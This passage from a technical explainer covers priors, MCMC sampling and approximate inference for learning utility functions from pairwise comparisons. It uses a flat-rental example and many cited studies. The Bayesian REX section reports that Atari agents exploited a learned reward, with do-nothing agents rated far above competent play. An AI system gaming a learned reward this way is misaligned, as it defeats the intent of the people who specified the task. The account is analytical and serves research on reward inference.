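It is best to finish these adjustments before looking at the answers. A researcher who keeps changing the prior until the simulations resemble the actual answers uses those answers twice, once to set the prior and once to update it, which makes the posterior too narrow.

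Whelan uses the same simulated distribution of answers, calculated with integrals, to compare priors. Two priors aren't equivalent if they give different probabilities to any set of possible answers. This test is useful because two priors can look quite different when written down and still make the same predictions about every choice. For instance, a normal prior with the same correlation ρ between every pair of utilities makes the same predictions as independent normal priors with the variance multiplied by 1 − ρ.

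### Four requirements for Bradley–Terry priors

When each option has its own utility in a table, Whelan proposes that a prior should meet four requirements:

1. Swapping two options leaves the prior unchanged.
2. Swapping winning and losing leaves it unchanged, so it doesn't matter whether the researcher asks which option is better or which is worse.
3. The prior is proper, meaning that its total probability is finite and can be scaled to 1.
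4. Leaving out an option that nobody has compared doesn't change the predictions about the others.

Several standard priors fail. A uniform prior over all utilities is improper, and the posterior is improper too if some group of options has never lost a comparison with the rest, which is common when comparisons are sparse. The Dirichlet prior, which makes the exponentials of the utilities sum to 1, treats winning and losing differently when there are three or more options.

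The Jeffreys prior, a standard "uninformative" choice derived from the likelihood, breaks the fourth requirement. With two options, it gives a 75% probability that two comparisons between them will have the same winner. Whelan calculated that adding a third option that is never compared raises this probability to 78%.

Two families of priors pass all four tests. One gives each utility an independent normal prior with the same mean and variance. The other is the type III generalized logistic distribution, whose density at utility u is proportional to [(1 + exp(−u))(1 + exp(u))]^(−η). It has the same effect as adding η wins and η losses for each option against an imaginary opponent with a utility of 0, so maximum likelihood software can use it with little modification. According to *Hierarchical Bayesian Bradley-Terry for Applications in Major League Baseball* (2017), the distribution with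 η = 1 resembles a normal prior with a variance of about 3.3, or a standard deviation of about 1.8.

Whelan had sports ratings in mind, where a prior that favours one team would be unfair. Jayasinghe and colleagues apply the requirements to ranking students' work, where the same concern arises. The first two requirements are less appealing for flats with descriptions. A researcher has good reason to expect the person to prefer the cheaper of two similar flats, and a monotone network breaks the second requirement by design.

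The other two conditions remain useful for utility networks. Any proper prior on the weights satisfies both, as long as the researcher decides in advance how to rescale the features. Otherwise, adding a penthouse to the list could change the average rent used for rescaling, which would also change the prior for all the other flats.

### Priors stated on functions

A researcher can state the prior on utilities directly, as in a Gaussian process, instead of working out what a prior on weights implies. For a network, they choose a set of options, including some that nobody has compared, and compute the network's utilities for them. They then add the log probability of those utilities, under the prior they want, to the training objective. The set must cover the options of interest, because the prior only affects the network's utilities for options in the set.

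In *Preferential Normalizing Flows*, Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami (2024) use a prior on functions because they found it difficult to devise a good one for network weights. They learn an expert's beliefs as a probability density by asking which of several possibilities the expert thinks most likely. They represent the density with a normalizing flow, a network that reshapes a simple distribution, such as a normal one, into a complicated one through reversible steps. The log of the density serves as the utility. Because the density has to integrate to 1, no constant can be added to the utility, but the utility's scale still depends on the assumed noise level.

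Flexible flows fail in two ways when data are scarce. Nearly all the probability mass can collapse onto a few small areas, or mass can diverge into regions far from anything the expert preferred. Mikkola and colleagues show both failures in flows trained on ten rankings. An ordinary utility network has the same underlying problem. The answers provide little information about options unlike those in the questions, so a flexible network may give such options implausibly high utilities.

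Their solution starts from a theorem about an expert who chooses from a very large set of candidates. If the candidates are spread evenly and the noise has a particular exponential form, the chosen option has exactly the distribution of the expert's beliefs. The options that win real comparisons should then roughly resemble samples from that distribution. The training objective therefore becomes

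sum of the log probabilities of the answers + sum of f(x) over the winning options x

where f(x) is the flow's log density. Raising the density at the winning options lowers it elsewhere, which counters divergence. Leaving any winning option with almost no density is costly, so the flow can't concentrate on just a few of them. The same term would be useless in an ordinary utility network, because adding a constant to all utilities would increase it without limit and change no prediction.

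Mikkola and colleagues tested this with a language model, Claude 3 Haiku, in place of a human expert. In each of 220 sets, the model ranked five descriptions of Californian neighbourhoods from most to least likely. They then compared the averages under the learned density with census data.

| Average | Census data | Flow without the functional prior | Flow with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms per household | 5.4 | 125 | 6.3 |
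| People per household | 3.1 | 1,290 | 3.4 |
| Neighbourhood population | 1,425 | 22,984 | 2,869 |

The language model's estimates may differ from the census figures, but a density with 1,290 people per household has clearly diverged. With the functional prior, the averages are plausible, although the population is still twice the real figure.

Strictly speaking, the extra term is not a prior, because it depends on which options won. It also uses each answer a second time. An ordinary prior matters less as answers accumulate, but this term grows with every question, so its errors persist. That fits a result on one two-dimensional test density, using rankings of five options. The error was measured as the Wasserstein distance, which is how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. It fell from 1.85 before training to 0.18 after 50 questions and 0.17 after 100, but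 rose to 0.23 after 1,000. Mikkola and colleagues also attribute this slight loss of accuracy to the prior being wrong. After 25 questions, the average error was 0.67, with a standard deviation across runs of 1.34, so some runs failed badly.

The method works least well with pairwise comparisons, because the theorem behind it is about choices from infinitely many options. With 100 questions about the same density, Mikkola and colleagues report errors of 0.11 for rankings of ten options, 0.17 for rankings of five and 0.70 for pairwise comparisons. Some of this difference comes from the amount of data, since a ranking of five options can give almost seven bits of information and a comparison only one.

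The same team, Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami (2025), later improved on the flow in *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*. They derived an exact relationship between the density of winning options and the expert's belief density. The slopes of the two log densities always point in the same direction, but the ratio of their sizes varies by location. They estimated this ratio and used it to correct a diffusion model of the winning options. With 1,000 comparisons per dimension, the new method had a smaller Wasserstein error than the flow on all eight test densities. They warn that the wrong weight penalty or noise level distorts the result, and that the method may not be robust below about 100 comparisons per dimension without careful tuning. For flats with ten features, reaching that threshold would take at least a thousand questions.

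### Priors learned from other people

Other people's answers are often the best source of a prior for someone new. In a linear model, the researcher can fit weights for each earlier participant and use the mean and covariance of those weights as the prior. Suppose earlier participants would pay £60 a month on average to save ten minutes of commuting, with a standard deviation of £30. The new person's first answers, taken alone, suggest £120, give or take £60. Combining the two gives £72, give or take £27. If further answers leave the new person's estimate at £120 but halve its uncertainty, the combined figure rises to £90.

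This prior works well for most people but poorly for people with unusual preferences, whose estimates start near the average and move slowly. Unlike pooling everyone's answers into one utility function, it lets a new person's answers eventually override the starting estimate.

Averaging the weights of several people's neural networks doesn't work in the same way, because two networks can represent the same utility function with very different weights. For example, swapping two hidden units changes the weights but not the function. A more practical approach is to train shared hidden layers on everyone's answers and learn a prior only for the last layer's weights, which differ from person to person.

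A psychological theory of how people choose can also supply a prior, sometimes called a cognitive model prior. The researcher trains the network on answers simulated from the theory, then continues training on the real answers. Pretraining alone sets only a starting point. To specify how strongly the theory should constrain the network, the researcher can add a normal prior centred on the pretrained weights, with a smaller standard deviation for a stronger constraint. Where real answers are few, the theory's mistakes will carry over into the utility function.

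A newer method trains a network to do the updating itself. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) prompts a language model with N example choices, followed by a new pair of texts. The model returns a utility and a confidence score for each text. The Bradley–Terry formula converts the difference in utility into the mean μ of a beta distribution over the choice probability. The two confidence scores determine the distribution's concentration τ, with a higher τ making it narrower. The weights stay fixed, so adapting to a new person requires only new examples in the prompt.

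During training, the loss for each pair is

−E[log z] + (λ/N) × KL(beta distribution, uniform distribution)

where z is the probability of the choice that the person actually made, E averages over the beta distribution, and λ sets the strength of the pull towards a uniform prior. Much of the useful prior knowledge lies elsewhere, in what the model has learned during training about how a few choices relate to the next one.

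Hong and colleagues prove that the loss for a single pair is lowest at a finite confidence, with τ = 2 + N/λ and μ = (1 + N/λ)/(2 + N/λ). This is the posterior from a uniform prior after N/λ wins in a row. With N = λ, this is one win, with a mean of 2/3, as in the beta example above. With λ = 0.1, as in their main experiments, one example in the prompt gives a mean of 0.92 and eight give 0.99. If the labels for indistinguishable pairs split 70 to 30, the best mean moves close to 0.7, but the best τ stays the same. In this idealised case, τ depends on how many examples the prompt contains and the λ the researcher chooses, and does not indicate whether the examples are relevant to the new pair.

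The model's accuracy on the RM-Bench benchmark rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64, about the same as an ordinary reward model's 70.2%. It could also follow unusual preferences. When the examples favoured the more harmful or dishonest answers, it predicted the reversed choices with up to 89% accuracy.

Hong and colleagues also reversed a fraction of the examples and measured the fraction of new pairs on which the model followed the reversed preference. With 32 examples, the two fractions differed by an average of 0.10 with the pull towards the uniform prior and 0.25 without it. The pull evidently makes the model respond more gradually. But matching the fractions may not be right for one inconsistent person. If 30% of their answers are random slips, the majority preference is still the best prediction for every pair.

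### Refitting under several priors

A sensitivity test shows which results depend on the prior. In an example that can be solved exactly, with the probit model and independent normal utilities, a person has chosen flat A over B and B over C. The researcher wants to predict the person's choice between A and C, and between A and a new flat, D.

| Prior standard deviation s | A over C | A over D |
|---|---|---|
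| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.73 |

All three priors favour A in both choices, so a recommendation of A doesn't depend on s, but the confidence in it does. Only the widest prior supports saying that the person would almost certainly choose A over C.

For a network, the researcher first lists the results that matter, such as the best flat and the probability that it beats the runner-up. They then refit the model with the prior scale halved and doubled, and with at least one different kind of prior, such as a Gaussian process or a network with tanh units instead of ReLU. Every alternative should pass the prior predictive check, since testing a prior that nobody would defend is of little use. The researcher should keep the choice precision fixed while changing the scale, because changes to the two can cancel out and make the results look more robust than they are.

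Changing the prior requires a full refit of the network. For a model with ten weights, it is enough to reweight the existing posterior draws, giving each an importance weight equal to its probability under the new prior divided by its probability under the old one. This fails for a network with 4,929 weights, because even widening the prior standard deviation by 10% can make the importance weights of typical draws differ by a factor of several thousand, so a handful of draws dominate the result.

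If the results disagree, the researcher can report the range or collect answers that help distinguish the priors. Repeated questions are particularly useful for estimating the scale. Suppose the person answers ten questions twice each and gives the same answer both times to nine. Under the assumptions of the one-comparison example, with an independent utility gap for each question, this favours s = 3 over s = 0.3 by about 19 to 1. It favours s = 3 over s = 1 by only 2.4 to 1, so a sensible analysis would keep both 1 and 3.

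## Sampling the posterior with Markov chains

Changing the prior means recomputing the posterior, and no formula gives the posterior for a neural network. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) can sample from the posterior without a formula. It builds a chain of candidate utility functions by proposing random changes and accepting or rejecting each one. The acceptance rule ensures that each candidate appears in the chain in proportion to its posterior probability.

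*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, rates MCMC as more faithful to the true posterior than variational approximations, but computationally intensive and sensitive to its settings. Much of the computation comes from large datasets, because each step must use either all the data or a noisy estimate from part of it. With sixty answers, a full pass through a small network takes about a millisecond, so the main difficulty is exploring the space of network weights, which has thousands of dimensions.

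### Metropolis sampling

The oldest MCMC method, the Metropolis algorithm, needs only the prior and the probabilities of the answers:

1. Start from some setting of the weights, w.
2. Propose a new setting, w′, by adding a small random number to each weight.
3. Divide the prior times the likelihood at w′ by the same product at w, and call the ratio R.
4. If R is at least 1, move to w′. Otherwise move with probability R, and stay at w if the move fails.
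5. Record the current setting, even if it is a repeat, and go back to step 2.

The posterior's normalizing constant appears in both the numerator and the denominator of R, so it cancels and there is no need to calculate it.

The earlier example has three equally probable candidates for the utilities of flats A, B and C, namely (3, 1, 0), (3, 2, 0) and (1, 3, 0). After the person picks A over B and B over C, the candidates' likelihoods are 0.64, 0.64 and 0.11. If each proposal is one of the other two candidates, picked at random, the chain always accepts a move from (3, 1, 0) to (3, 2, 0), but accepts a move from (3, 1, 0) to (1, 3, 0) only 18% of the time. From (1, 3, 0), it accepts any proposal.

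Over 1,000 steps, a long chain is at (3, 1, 0) for about 460 steps, at (3, 2, 0) for about 460 and at (1, 3, 0) for about 80. It moves from (3, 1, 0) to (1, 3, 0) about 40 times and back about 40 times. Because moves between every pair of candidates are equally frequent in both directions, the shares stay at 46%, 46% and 8%, which is the exact posterior.

The early part of a chain depends on where it started, so researchers discard it as "burn-in". Successive draws also resemble each other, so a thousand of them may carry no more information than fifty independent ones. Step size affects both problems because tiny steps barely move the chain and large ones mostly land on improbable settings, which the chain rejects.

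This trade-off gets worse as the number of weights grows. For a normal posterior with d equally uncertain weights, the best step changes each weight by about 2.4/√d standard deviations, and the chain then accepts about 23% of proposals. At that step size, the chain needs about eight proposals to move each of ten weights by one standard deviation, and about 3,700 for the 4,929 weights of the flat-scoring network. *Bayesian Neural Network Surrogates for Bayesian Optimization of Carbon Capture and Storage* (2025) notes the same limitation and describes Hamiltonian Monte Carlo as often more efficient for networks.

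### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and NUTS

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) replaces the blind steps with long, guided ones. It treats minus the logarithm of prior times likelihood as the height of a landscape, U(w), so that probable settings lie in valleys. It then gives the current setting a random push and follows it across the landscape, as if it were a ball rolling without friction:

1. Draw a random momentum r for each weight from a standard normal distribution.
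2. Change r by −ε/2 times the slope of U, change w by ε times r, and change r by −ε/2 times the slope at the new w. Do this L times.
3. Compute the energy H = U(w) + |r|²/2 at the start and at the end. Accept the end point with probability exp(H at the start − H at the end), or always if H has fallen.
4. Record the current w, discard the momentum and start again.

If the simulation were exact, the ball would conserve its energy and HMC would accept every move. Because the simulation uses finite steps of size ε, the path is slightly wrong, and step 3 corrects for this.

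Suppose a linear utility function has one feature, its weight has a standard normal prior, and the person has chosen a flat with one more unit of that feature than the alternative. At w = 0, Bradley–Terry gives this answer a probability of 0.5, and the slope of U is −0.5. With r = 0.4 and ε = 0.5, one round of step 2 takes w to 0.26 and r to 0.57. H falls from 0.773 to 0.766, so HMC accepts the move.

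The slopes HMC needs take little extra work to compute. *Extracting Barrier Distributions from Fusion Cross Sections* (2026), a physics paper that uses Bayesian networks, points out that the automatic differentiation used to train a network also computes them.

The step size ε and the number of steps L are harder to choose. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) warns that bad choices leave successive draws highly correlated or cause too many rejections, and that larger networks are more sensitive to these choices. The No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS) sets both automatically. It extends the path forwards or backwards in time, doubling its length until the two ends begin to approach each other, and takes its next draw from the points on that path. During warm-up, it also adjusts ε until the acceptance rate is near a target such as 80%, then fixes ε because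 further adaptation could distort the draws.

The automatic settings make a large difference. *Connecting the Dots* (Sommer, Wimmer and colleagues, 2024) compared the two samplers on small networks that predict numerical outcomes. With fixed settings, HMC produced a chain that predicted better than a linear model in only 1% of the experiments, while NUTS did far better.

### Why network posteriors are hard to sample

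Swapping two hidden units in the same layer leaves the utility function unchanged, so two layers of 64 units have (64!)², or about 10¹⁷⁸, equivalent arrangements. If the prior treats all the units in a layer alike, every peak in the posterior has that many copies. With tanh, reversing the signs of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights produces still more copies.

No chain will visit every copy of a peak, but it doesn't need to, since the copies represent the same utility function. It does need to visit peaks that represent different functions. For example, one function might explain the answers by a dislike of long commutes, and another by a dislike of the suburbs. If the parameter settings between their peaks are very improbable, a chain that starts at one peak may never reach the other.

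Networks also have directions in which the weights can change without affecting the fit. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) analyses one source of these directions in networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU units. Two units can replace one if the first has all the original unit's weights multiplied by √c and the second has them all multiplied by √(1 − c). Any c between 0 and 1 gives the same function and the same sum of squared weights, so a normal prior doesn't favour any value, and c would remain uncertain even with unlimited data.

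With sparse answers, such directions make up nearly all of the space. Near any setting of the weights, at most sixty independent directions of small change can affect the sixty utility gaps, which leaves at least 4,869 directions in the flat-scoring network where the answers have no first-order effect. Kobialka, Sommer and colleagues (2026) use a local approximation in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* to show that the posterior is as wide as the prior in these directions. A sampler therefore needs steps short enough for the few narrow directions and paths long enough for the many wide ones.

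Some of the wide directions are harmless, like the one Rügamer describes. Others keep the sixty utility gaps the same but change the utilities of flats the person never compared. A sampler has to explore this second kind properly, because most of the model uncertainty lies along it.

Having few answers makes the posterior easier to sample in one respect. Sommer and colleagues note that a weak prior and a small dataset give a smoother posterior with less pronounced peaks. In a seven-layer network, they also found that the chains were confined to separate peaks mainly in the first layer and moved much more freely in the middle layers.

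### Chains that never get going

The most common failure in their experiments was that many chains got stuck almost immediately and never left the area where they started. The table gives the share of NUTS chains that predicted better than a linear model on two of the datasets.

| Units in each hidden layer | ReLU | tanh |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 69% and 88% | 100% and 100% |
| 64 | 8% and 17% | 56% and 53% |
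| 16, 16 | 0% and 6% | 92% and 97% |
| 32, 32, 32 | 0% and 0% | 31% and 39% |

ReLU units output zero for negative inputs, so a bad starting point can leave a chain on a plateau with no slope to follow. Kobialka and colleagues calculate that each added unit halves the chance that all units are inactive. The wider networks in the table still did worse, so the scale of the prior is a more likely cause. Sommer and colleagues observed the same failure when the prior variance was not adjusted for layer size.

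A utility network can have an equally bad starting point. A random draw from the standard normal prior that gave utility gaps a standard deviation of about 104 contradicts about half of sixty answers, by roughly 80 units each, so its log likelihood is around −2,500. A network that gave every flat the same utility would have a log likelihood of −42.

Ordinary training gives the chains a better starting point. Sommer and colleagues trained several networks from different random weights and started one chain from each. This let them shorten the warm-up from 10,000 steps to 100, and the ReLU networks worked except on a dataset on the strength of concrete. There, the average error with 100 draws per chain was 0.70, compared with 0.63 for a linear model, but it fell to 0.31 with 1,000 draws.

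The same approach should work for pairwise comparisons, provided the training objective includes the prior. Otherwise, training may scale up the utilities so much that the chain starts far from any parameter values that are probable under the posterior.

Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, argue that sampling is now practical for neural networks. They say it takes about as long as the training that finds the starting point, down from ten to a hundred times as long. They cite results for networks with 11 to 73 million weights in which sampling did at least as well as other methods on accuracy or measures of uncertainty. They also argue that the accept-or-reject step matters less than good starting points and enough draws, and that it slows sampling in very large networks because it rejects almost every proposed move. At a few thousand weights, there is little reason to drop this step.

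Their main practical worry is how much computation prediction takes, since a thousand draws means running a thousand networks. For a list of 100 flats and a small network, that takes seconds at most. But both authors develop these samplers, and their evidence comes from ordinary regression, image and language tasks, not pairwise comparisons.

### Sampling only the last layer

Freezing every layer except a linear last one removes most of these difficulties, because hidden units can no longer be swapped. If the answers follow a Bradley–Terry model and the remaining weights have a normal prior, the posterior has a single peak, so even plain Metropolis sampling can work.

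*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) used this approach to learn what counts as good play in five Atari games. Its method, Bayesian REX, starts from 12 recordings of mediocre play, ranked from worst to best. The ranking implies 66 pairwise comparisons, close to the sixty answers in the flat example.

A network first learns to turn the game screen into 64 features. It trains partly on the comparisons and partly on tasks that need no preferences, such as predicting which action the player took between two screens or how much time separates them. Brown and colleagues then freeze the features and add them up over each recording. The utility of a recording is the weighted sum of these 64 totals, so testing new weights takes only a few hundred multiplications.

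The sampler starts from random weights, scaled so that their squares add up to 1. At each step it adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 to every weight, rescales them so that their squares again add up to 1, and applies the Metropolis rule with the Bradley–Terry likelihood. Brown and colleagues ran 200,000 steps, discarded the first 5,000 and kept every twentieth, leaving 9,750 draws. Generating 100,000 draws took about five minutes on a laptop.

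Fixing the length of the weights removes the scale ambiguity, but it makes the value of the choice precision a substantive assumption. Brown and colleagues set it to 1, so the size of the features determines how consistent the ranking should be under the model. They also exclude any weights that give the worst recording a negative total. This rules out some preferences because the weighted sum has no constant term to shift, although they describe the rule as a harmless shift.

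Game-playing agents trained on the inferred utilities beat the best recording in all five games. In Breakout they scored about 390 points, compared with 32 for the best recording. The posterior also helped to expose a loophole. In Beam Rider, an agent that did nothing survived for a very long time and scored no points, but its average utility across the draws was 102.5, compared with 57.6 for a competent agent. The wide spread of its utility across the draws gave reason for suspicion, since its fifth percentile was −1,557, compared with 31.5 for the competent agent.

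In Seaquest, that warning failed.

| Seaquest agent | Average utility | Fifth percentile | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 55.8 | 25.3 | 888 |
| Does nothing | 2,472 | 843 | 0 |
| Does nothing, after one more ranked recording | −322 | −578 | 0 |

The posterior gave high probability to weights that rated doing nothing far above competent play. Adding one recording of an idle agent, ranked by its score, reversed the result. The model still used the same 64 features, so some weights on them could express the right preference. Before the recording was added, either the chain had failed to sample those weights or the model had given them too little probability.

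The likelihood probably contributed to the overconfidence. It treats the 66 comparisons as independent, but they all come from one ranking of 12 recordings, which carries at most 29 bits of information. The comparisons also contained no human error, because the rankings came from the game scores.

Last-layer sampling also treats the features as known, a weakness that no sampler can fix. If the frozen layers give two flats identical features, every posterior draw gives them the same utility, so the posterior has no uncertainty about the gap between them. Brown and colleagues say that their safety bounds depend on good features, and they leave the detection of missing features to future work. They added the other tasks because they worried that features trained only on the comparisons would overfit. A researcher can get some idea of the missing uncertainty by repeating the analysis with features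 from separately trained networks.

### HMC on pairwise comparisons

The most direct evidence on sampling a whole utility network comes from the discouraging NUTS tests by Wang and colleagues mentioned earlier. In the linear case, with true weights of 1 and 2, the posterior correlation between the weights rose only slowly towards 1.

The network had a single input, two hidden layers of 100 and 10 Swish units, and standard normal priors on all 1,221 weights and biases. The true utility function was √x + 0.42 sin(2x). With 100 comparisons, the network fitted this function poorly and its last-layer weights barely moved from the prior. With 2,000 comparisons, the fit was good and those weights moved well away from the prior.

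Wang and colleagues conclude that HMC needs too many comparisons to be useful here, and they blame the independent priors.

The linear case allows a check of this explanation that their paper does not make. Suppose the choice model, like the simulated person, makes no errors. Each answer then rules out every pair of weights on one side of a line through zero. The remaining pairs form a wedge, or a cone if there are more than two weights, and the posterior is the prior restricted to that wedge. Multiplying both weights by the same positive number keeps them in the wedge, so the length of the weight vector keeps its prior distribution however many answers the person gives. The answers narrow down only its direction.

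The correlation now depends only on how uncertain the direction is. If δ is the standard deviation of the direction in radians, and k is approximately 4.7δ², then for true weights in the ratio 1 to 2

correlation ≈ (1 − k)/√(1 + 4.25k + k²)

Solving for δ translates the published correlations into angles and ratios.

| Comparisons | Correlation | Standard deviation of direction | Ratio of the weights, within one standard deviation |
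|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.75 | 8° | 0.33 to 0.70 |
| 40 | 0.85 | 6° | 0.37 to 0.64 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 3° | 0.43 to 0.58 |

An uncertainty of eight degrees is reasonable after 20 one-bit answers. If the differences between the options point in random directions, 20 error-free answers leave a wedge about 17 degrees wide on average, and every ratio inside it fits all the answers.

Replacing the independent priors would not be a sensible fix, because a prior with a correlation near 1 would have to favour a particular ratio of the weights before the first answer. Correlation is also a poor target. If the researcher fixed the length of the weight vector, as Brown and colleagues do, raising one weight would lower the other, so the correlation would be close to −1 even if the ratio were known almost exactly.

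The error-free model only approximates the experiment. It predicts that the standard deviation of the direction falls to about 5°, 2.5° and 1°, but the decline in the table is slower. This suggests that the likelihood allowed for mistakes, which would fit the earlier suspicion that standard normal weights made the answers look noisy. If so, the answers also give some information about the length, and the angles in the table are somewhat too large. Wang and colleagues do not specify the likelihood when they describe the experiment.

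None of this explains why the network fitted poorly. The unchanged last-layer weights are weak evidence that it had learned nothing. Kobialka and colleagues ran up to 10,000 chains on networks larger than their tasks required, and found that many individual weights had posteriors almost identical to their priors even though the networks predicted well; the information was in the relationships between weights. However, the first and last layers departed from this pattern most often, and the poor fit remains a problem whatever the weights look like.

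The size of the utilities can't be the whole explanation either. If ReLU is substituted for Swish, the utility gap between inputs of 2 and 6 has a standard deviation of roughly 60 under this prior. Under the model, answers should therefore be almost error-free, and 100 of them should narrow the posterior considerably. Huang and colleagues' network had hidden layers of the same sizes and only an approximate posterior, yet it correctly predicted 84–87% of new choices after 100 answers.

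That suggests that the sampler was the problem. The experiment used Swish, also called SiLU, which is one of the activation functions with which Sommer and colleagues saw chains get stuck, and its prior variance did not depend on the size of the layers. The chains may also have been too short. In a separate test on ordinary numerical data, Wang and colleagues used 50 warm-up steps and 50 draws, whereas Sommer and colleagues typically used 10,000 warm-up steps and thousands of draws. If the chains in the comparison experiment were similarly short, the sampler may never have reached the settings that fit the answers.

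There is also evidence against this explanation. In the test on numerical data, larger Swish networks sampled with those short chains performed about as well as an ensemble. The comparison network also fitted well once it had 2,000 answers, although the larger dataset would have given the sampler steeper slopes to follow.

One could help identify the cause by training the network on the 100 answers, with the prior included, and starting several chains from the trained weights. If the chains stayed among well-fitting utility functions, the original sampler had probably failed to find them. If long chains drifted away and all settled on poorly fitting functions, the problem would be the prior or the likelihood. Until someone tries this, the original result is a reason to be careful with standard normal priors and default settings, but it doesn't show that HMC can't learn from sparse comparisons.

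### Checking the chains

No test can prove that a chain has covered the posterior, but several can show that it hasn't. The usual one is to run at least four chains from different starting points and compare them. For any quantity of interest, let W be the average variance within a chain and V the variance of the chains' means. For long chains, the standard statistic is approximately

R̂ = √(1 + V/W)

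Suppose two chains both give the utility gap between two flats a standard deviation of 1, but their means are 1 and 3. Then V is 2 and R̂ is 1.73, so the chains clearly differ. If the means were 1.9 and 2.1, R̂ would be 1.01, which is a common upper limit.

Computing R̂ for individual weights is misleading in a neural network. Two chains can represent the same utility functions with their hidden units in a different order, which makes R̂ large even though the functions are the same. Sommer and colleagues found that weights in the middle layers vary so much within each chain that their R̂ looks low, so averaging R̂ over all the weights can hide real problems.

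The researcher should instead compute R̂ for utility gaps and choice probabilities, including those for flats the person never compared. Gaps are better than raw utilities because adding a constant to every utility leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. If the choice precision varies between draws, the researcher should multiply each gap by its draw's precision before computing R̂.

Sommer and colleagues criticise even this version, having found well-calibrated models whose chains made different predictions. They argue that a diagnostic shouldn't penalise chains for finding different peaks, and prefer to check each chain separately by comparing its successive quarters and seeing whether its predictive score levels off. Sommer and Rügamer say that developing better diagnostics is an open problem, and accept that nobody can guarantee convergence for a large network.

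For a utility function, disagreement between chains still matters. If half the chains favour flat A and half favour flat B, averaging them weights the two groups equally, although the peaks they sampled may have posterior probabilities of 90% and 10%. The researcher should run more chains and report the disagreement if it persists. Kobialka and colleagues found that predictive scores stopped improving after 10 to 20 chains. Stopping at one or two is risky. In Sommer and colleagues' tests, predictions were overconfident with few chains and became close to calibrated as the number of chains grew.

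The number of draws matters less. With 100 independent draws, the sampling error in an average choice probability is at most about 5 percentage points, and with 1,000 it is under 2. Successive draws are correlated, so these figures apply to the effective sample size, which standard software estimates for each quantity.

Cases with known results test the code as well as the sampler. With no comparisons, the draws should reproduce the prior, including the standard deviation of the utility gaps. With one comparison, a probit model and independent standard normal utilities, the probability of repeating the same choice should be 0.73, as in the exact calculation above.

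The most thorough check is to recover known utility functions from simulated answers:

1. Draw a utility function from the prior.
2. Simulate answers to the real list of questions using the assumed choice model.
3. Run the sampler on these answers and keep 99 nearly independent draws.
4. For a few important utility gaps, count how many draws fall below the true value.
5. Repeat a hundred times or more with new utility functions.

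If the sampler works, every count from 0 to 99 is equally likely, because the true utility function is also a draw from the posterior. Counts clustered near 0 and 99 mean the sampler's posterior is too narrow, and counts clustered in the middle mean it is too wide.

Drawing the true function from the prior is essential. In the simulated check, the prior and choice model are correct by construction, so a bad result can only come from the computation. Wang and colleagues tested recovery with a single curve they chose themselves, so a bad result there could have come from either the prior or the sampler.

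## Ensembles and other substitutes for sampling

Choosing each question based on the last answer requires updating the posterior after every answer, and sixty rounds of sampling can take hours even for a small network. Researchers therefore often use a faster substitute that produces a set of utility functions in place of posterior draws. These substitutes differ in which kinds of uncertainty they leave out.

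### Ensembles

To build an ensemble, a researcher trains the same network several times on the same answers, each time from different random starting weights. The networks' predictions of the utility gap between two flats agree where the answers determine that gap and tend to differ elsewhere. The researcher treats the spread of these predictions as model uncertainty.

Training does not ensure that the share of networks near a peak matches that peak's posterior probability. Ensembles are also usually small. Suppose 10% of the posterior probability belongs to utility functions that rank flat B first. Even if the members were perfect posterior draws, an ensemble of five would contain no such function 59% of the time, and an ensemble of 20 would contain none 12% of the time.

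Weight decay can remove disagreement between ensemble members where it should be largest. Suppose both flats in every question were on the same floor, so the answers contain no information about whether the person likes living high up. In a linear model, weight decay pulls every member's weight on floor number to zero, so the members agree perfectly about its effect. *RewardUQ* (Yang, Stante and colleagues, 2026) instead pulls each network towards its own starting weights. If those are drawn from the prior, the members keep the prior's full spread of weights on floor number.

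Training every member on the same answers leaves the ensemble too narrow where there is evidence. If a single weight has a standard normal prior and is measured once with normal noise of variance 1, its exact posterior variance is 1/2. Each member settles halfway between its starting weight, drawn from the prior, and the measurement, so the variance across members is only 1/4. Adding fresh noise to the measurement for each member would supply the missing 1/4. With pairwise comparisons, researchers can instead train each member on a random resample of the answers, but a resample of 60 leaves out about 22 of the original answers.

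### Variational inference

Variational inference turns the search for a posterior into ordinary training. The researcher picks a simple family of distributions over the weights, usually an independent normal distribution for each one, and adjusts the means and standard deviations to minimise

average loss over draws from q + λ × KL(q, prior)

Here q is the fitted distribution, the loss is minus the log probability of all the answers, and the KL term measures how far q is from the prior. With λ = 1, the result is the member of the family closest to the posterior, measured by KL(q, posterior).

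Independent distributions cannot represent weights that vary together. Suppose two weights have posterior standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of 0.95. The best independent approximation gives each a standard deviation of 0.31. The sum of the weights, which reflects how much the person cares about the two features overall, has a standard deviation of 0.44 instead of 1.97. The difference between the weights, which reflects the trade-off between the features, has a standard deviation of 0.44 instead of 0.32. The approximation therefore greatly understates the uncertainty about overall scale and somewhat overstates the uncertainty about the trade-off.

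Many researchers also reduce λ, the weight on the prior term. Dividing the whole objective by λ shows that this is equivalent to counting every answer 1/λ times, so λ = 0.5 counts each answer twice. Wang and colleagues used λ = 0.00001, which counts each answer 100,000 times. This is less extreme than it sounds because they used hinge loss. The loss is zero for all networks that satisfy every answer by the margin, so the prior still determines which of them is chosen. But such a small λ makes almost no allowance for mistaken answers, and their simulated decision makers did make mistakes.

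### Eight networks against one distribution

Wang and colleagues also tested a variational monotone network on the six design problems described earlier. Overall, it found better designs than the Gaussian process but worse ones than the ensemble of eight monotone networks, which used the same rule for choosing questions.

The table compares the variational network with the other two models, whose accuracies and training times were given earlier. Each range covers the six problems after the initial 10 or 20 comparisons.

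| Model | Choices predicted | Average probability given to the actual choice | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 82–92% | 0.62–0.67 | 0.3–0.5 seconds |
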